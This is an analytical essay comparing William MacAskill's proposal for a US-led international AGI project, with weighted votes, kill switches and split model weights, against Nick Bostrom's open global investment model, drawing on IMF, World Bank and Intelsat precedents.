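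The argument for weighting also doesn't explain why the United States should have 52% of the votes. That share would give it about four times as many votes per resident as the other eight founders. It would hold 78% of the founders' votes, although it accounts for only about 60% of their combined economy. MacAskill defends the number as feasible. He argues that the United States dominates AI and that the likely alternative is a project it controls completely, and he assumes it would not accept less influence. He acknowledges that most of the world's population would be underrepresented. The number is therefore a guess about what the United States would accept, and negotiators who guess differently could choose another.

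The companion note acknowledges that fixed weights, even if proportionate at the start, could become very disproportionate as countries changed. Its footnotes propose keeping the first arrangements temporary, because designing a good world government is very hard and people may do it better later, with AI's help. The draft treaty is therefore interim, and requires definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

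The IMF deals with the same problem through general reviews of quotas, which its treaty requires at least every five years. In its April 2026 principles for reform, the IMF (2026) wants changes in quota shares to better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while protecting the poorest members and avoiding large changes in any single review. A review doesn't have to change anything, and the latest one left shares as they were. But the IMF at least accepts that votes should follow economic change, and it regularly considers whether to adjust them.

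Reviews of this kind would suit an AGI project badly if they followed economic size, because they would give more votes to the country that grew fastest, which fixed weights are supposed to prevent. Five years could also be too long to wait between reviews. MacAskill considers a future in which the economy doubles every year. After five years it would be 32 times as large, while the votes would still reflect a bargain made before AGI existed.

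## Would the leading country be bound, and would other countries accept the terms?

A voting rule restrains a powerful country only while that country chooses to obey it. The United States gave up its majority at Intelsat as agreed, but control of AGI might let it disregard its allies permanently, which control of a few telephone satellites would not have done. MacAskill's proposal therefore adds physical safeguards to the voting rules.

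### Could the United States seize the project?

The project would put half its data centres in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The Forethought note proposes two protections in case the United States took full control once the project had built AGI. Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder one part, and decrypting them would require six founders to agree.

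MacAskill suggests splitting the weights using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard technique from cryptography. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a polynomial curve of degree five. The project would pick a random degree-five curve that passes through the secret key at a fixed position, and give each founder a different point on it. Any six founders could then reconstruct the curve and read off the key, while five would learn nothing about the key.

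This protects a stored copy. But a computer needs the weights in usable form to run or keep training a model, so whoever controlled an American data centre could try to copy them while the model was running. The safeguard needs hardware that can use the weights without revealing them to its operators, and MacAskill proposes it only "if technically feasible".

The kill switches would have to keep working on machines that American technicians maintain and American soldiers could surround. To use them in time, the allies would have to notice a seizure before the United States moved the weights elsewhere. They would also have to be willing to shut down something they had helped pay for and to anger the United States.

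MacAskill does not say how many founders would have to act together to halt the American data centres. If one were enough, New Zealand could do it alone. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes an alternative in which several countries regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. The hardware would then enforce a kind of collective veto. If the eight other founders sent messages and the data centres needed three, any six founders could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not.

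MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. In his milder alternative, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If those fractions matched the founders' equity, the eight allies together could destroy 22% of the chips, and the United States would keep the other 78%.

The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the split weights. It specifies only where the computers would be, though this would still give the allies some leverage, since half the computers would be outside the United States. A treaty meant to bind the United States should include both safeguards, and probably require them to be working before the first large training run.

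### Do strong members exploit weak ones?

Even if the United States obeyed the rules, weighting votes by financial contribution could let the strongest members run the organisation for their own benefit. In the World Inequality Lab working paper *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) make a detailed statistical case that this happens at the IMF and the World Bank. They collected data on contributions, votes and spending at more than 60 international organisations since 1920.

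When countries are sorted by income per person into five groups with equal populations, 1% of the IMF's votes costs the poorest group about 26 times as large a share of its GDP as it costs the richest group. At the World Bank, the ratio is about 21. The richest group holds close to 70% of the IMF's votes.

However, every IMF vote beyond the basic ones costs rich and poor countries the same amount. The ratio mostly reflects the size of economies. In the paper's model, a country with half the GDP must give up twice the share of its GDP for the same votes. Equity in an AGI project would work the same way. One percent of a $1 trillion project would cost $10 billion, which is 0.25% of a year's output for a $4 trillion economy and 4% for a $250 billion one. The poorest countries also pay in more relative to GDP than the richest do, which is a stronger sign of unfairness, although a larger quota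 lets them borrow more.

The paper's second finding concerns who gets the money. Druschke and Nievas count the cooperation agreements that each developing country signed over five years with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that hold about 41% of the IMF's votes. They call the top quarter of countries aligned. For the UN, they count agreements with the five permanent members of the Security Council instead. The results for 2010–23 are:

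| Source of funds | Funds going to aligned countries | Those recipients' share of developing-country population | Their share of developing-country GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's main lending arm | 70% | 52% | 48% |
| IMF | 67% | 6% | 3% |
| World Bank's arm for the poorest countries | 51% | 37% | 16% |
| United Nations | 20% | 26% | 26% |

The IMF's figures look the worst, but it lends mainly in crises, and the population column counts only aligned countries that received money. It would be fairer to compare those countries with all the IMF's borrowers. The UN's 20% also depends heavily on China and India. Without them it rises to 82%, but so does the aligned countries' share of the population.

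Alignment and lending could be correlated for reasons unrelated to votes. Countries with many agreements may have governments that lenders trust, or may sign agreements because they hope for loans. After adjusting for GDP, population and the year, the paper finds that a military alliance with a G7 member is associated with about 80% more lending from the World Bank's main arm and 177% more from the IMF. It finds no such link at the UN. But when it compares each country with its own past, UN spending also rises with alignment, by about 2.6% per additional agreement, compared with 1.5% for lending from the World Bank's main arm.

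Their best test uses elections that changed the government. When an aligned government lost office, lending from the Bank's main arm over the next few years was about 36% lower than after other changes of government. In the main version of the test, much of this gap came from higher lending after those other changes, but a simpler before-and-after version does show lending falling when an aligned government loses. The IMF results are too imprecise to show whether the same pattern holds there. They warn against reading any of these results as strictly causal.

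The evidence that politics affects World Bank lending is fairly good, but the evidence that weighted voting is the reason is much weaker. The Bank's arm for the poorest countries also weights votes by contribution, yet the paper finds no reliable link there between political alignment and lending. That arm divides its money largely by a formula based on performance, population and income, which leaves less room for favouritism.

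MacAskill's fixed formula for sharing equity among countries in good standing should protect weak countries better than case-by-case decisions would. But members would vote on which countries are in good standing, and a country that lost that status would lose its equity and all AI-related trade. Strong members could do more harm to weak ones through that vote than through the division of profits.

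In its survey of voting rules, Forethought thinks weighted votes would be acceptable at least among Western allies. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where votes are weighted by contributions and China is a member but the United States is not. By Forethought's figures, Britain has around 3% of the votes and the Netherlands around 1%. Forethought also treats the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, as a warning about what can happen without weighted voting. Developing countries apparently refused weighted voting there in 1994, and the United States stayed out.

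Both cases are weak evidence. Forethought calls its survey a rough note and acknowledges that countries may accept weighted votes only in lending institutions. A country with 3% of the votes in a development bank risks some capital and can still borrow, lend and build elsewhere. In MacAskill's project, it would also promise not to train its own frontier models without approval. A single absence from the Seabed Authority cannot show that the voting rule caused it, and Druschke and Nievas cite the UN as a counterexample. Rich countries have stayed in the UN and pay a larger share of GDP than poor ones do, although their contributions give them no extra votes in the General Assembly. But the UN has never asked them to share a technology as valuable as AGI.

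### Does the United States need partners?

MacAskill's first reason for the United States to join is that other countries would share the cost. If the project cost $1 trillion, the other eight founders' 15% would bring in $150 billion. That is a lot of money for those governments, but American technology companies already spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres and equipment, largely for AI. Bostrom observed in 2025 that private investors had so far supplied enough capital, though fewer of them could keep up as costs rose.

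MacAskill expects cost-sharing to matter most if American leaders think AI is about as important as electricity or the internet. If they expected AI to improve itself explosively, they would pay far more to lead, and the allies' money would matter less. The financial argument is therefore weaker in the case where he thinks an international project is more likely.

The allies' stronger source of leverage is the supply of advanced chips. In March 2025 Forethought described two companies as currently irreplaceable: ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. The United States did not depend on any ally's technology for its satellites, but with AI the Dutch government could threaten to withhold machines or sell them to China, and several countries could threaten to close their markets to American AI.

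Carrying out these threats would hurt the allies, many of which rely on the United States for defence. The threats would also weaken over time, because a ban on new equipment would not remove the chips the United States already has, and the country could build up its own industry. The founders would not have Taiwan's leverage, because MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the group. He advises the other democracies to form a coalition before talks begin, much as the Europeans did at Intelsat. But Forethought notes that the Intelsat talks went quickly partly because the Europeans were weak, and that stronger allies may hold out for longer.

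The allies also have some leverage because many leading researchers are not American, and some might prefer an international project to one that left the United States dominant. But the researchers' preferences will matter less if AI systems do more of the research.

Technology is harder to share when it has military importance. Intelsat was mainly commercial, and armed forces built separate classified systems. Even so, American export controls made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from the military side. AGI could help with intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, and the same model could do both civilian and military work. To address this, Forethought proposed in 2025 limiting membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes, but MacAskill's later list of founders includes other countries. According to the survey of voting rules, security organisations are more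 likely to require unanimity, as NATO does, so countries may be less willing to accept weighted votes in a project with military uses.

Governments also have less to pool than they did in 1964, when the US government had developed much of the satellite technology. Private companies now develop the leading AI models and own nearly all the chips. MacAskill proposes that the project hire one or more of these companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Bostrom doubts that contract work would appeal to the companies as much as running their own projects.

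AGI's potential value works in the plan's favour. Forethought put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion in 2025, and AGI could be worth far more. Even a small share of that could persuade an ally to accept unequal terms, especially if the alternative were an American project that gave it nothing. MacAskill argues that, at worst, countries outside an American project could lose all power over their future.

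The main ideas for international cooperation on AI that governments took up in 2026 concerned rules and research rather than a jointly owned developer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international body to set standards and verify compliance. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, but the United States, Britain and Japan did not, so the countries that MacAskill wants as founders were split.

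The American initiatives are no closer to his plan. In June the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition on AI rules at a G7 lunch, which produced no binding commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). In October the United States and 16 other countries agreed to promote AI for science and wider access to computing (IANS, 2026, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*). President Trump and AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment in September that leaves audits to the companies' own boards, according to a critical account (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

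MacAskill did not expect governments to adopt his plan under ordinary conditions. He wrote it so that a good version would exist if some event suddenly changed political opinion.

### Selling votes to investors

Votes could also depend on investment without a new international organisation. Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the AI industry already roughly resembles this model, since investors anywhere can buy shares in several of the large AI companies.

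A company can separate profits from votes by issuing several classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. It could also give some class C shares to key parties at the start.

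Voting power could depend more on the class of shares an investor holds than on the amount invested. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and a founder holds one class C share, which carries 1,000 votes, while everyone else holds class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founder has 1,000 votes to the others' 999, and so controls the company while receiving a thousandth of its profits. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, but his model does not require it.

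| | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can hold votes | Governments | Anyone, subject to the share classes |
| Who makes ordinary decisions | The United States, with 52% of the votes | The company's managers and board |
| What the US government can do | Pass ordinary decisions and block major ones | Block products or halt development by law |
| What other governments can do | Help to pass or block major decisions | Buy shares, regulate sales at home, seize data centres on their territory |
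| Who pays | Mostly governments | Mostly private investors and existing state funds |

Bostrom sees the division of power between company and government as an advantage, because each could block the other. His model would also be quicker to set up than a treaty, use property law that courts already understand, and need no large public budgets. But he accepts that other governments might find an official partnership more legitimate than an American company, and might prefer an arrangement whose profits the United States did not tax.

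Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than a purely American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, 4.2% of the world's people, shared the project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both numbers are extremely high, and he does not calculate one for Intelsat for AGI, which would set aside some equity for non-members. Votes could also be more concentrated than shares, since three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

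One published objection is that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in the critic's view, have made the world less safe. Bostrom replies that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily without making the rates confiscatory. He criticises Intelsat for AGI on the grounds that a treaty would be slow and that an international project would not by itself prevent rivals. MacAskill worries that his project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

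Selling shares abroad would not remove the danger that the host country takes over the company. Bostrom notes that American officials can already block foreign stakes in defence contractors or restrict the votes attached to them. He thinks an AGI company could be even more vulnerable, because it would earn huge profits while employing few people and might be blamed for destroying jobs. His main protection, besides kill switches and data centres abroad, is that rich and powerful Americans would own shares and defend the company against their own government. But the government could take only the foreigners' shares, which would leave those Americans little reason to resist.
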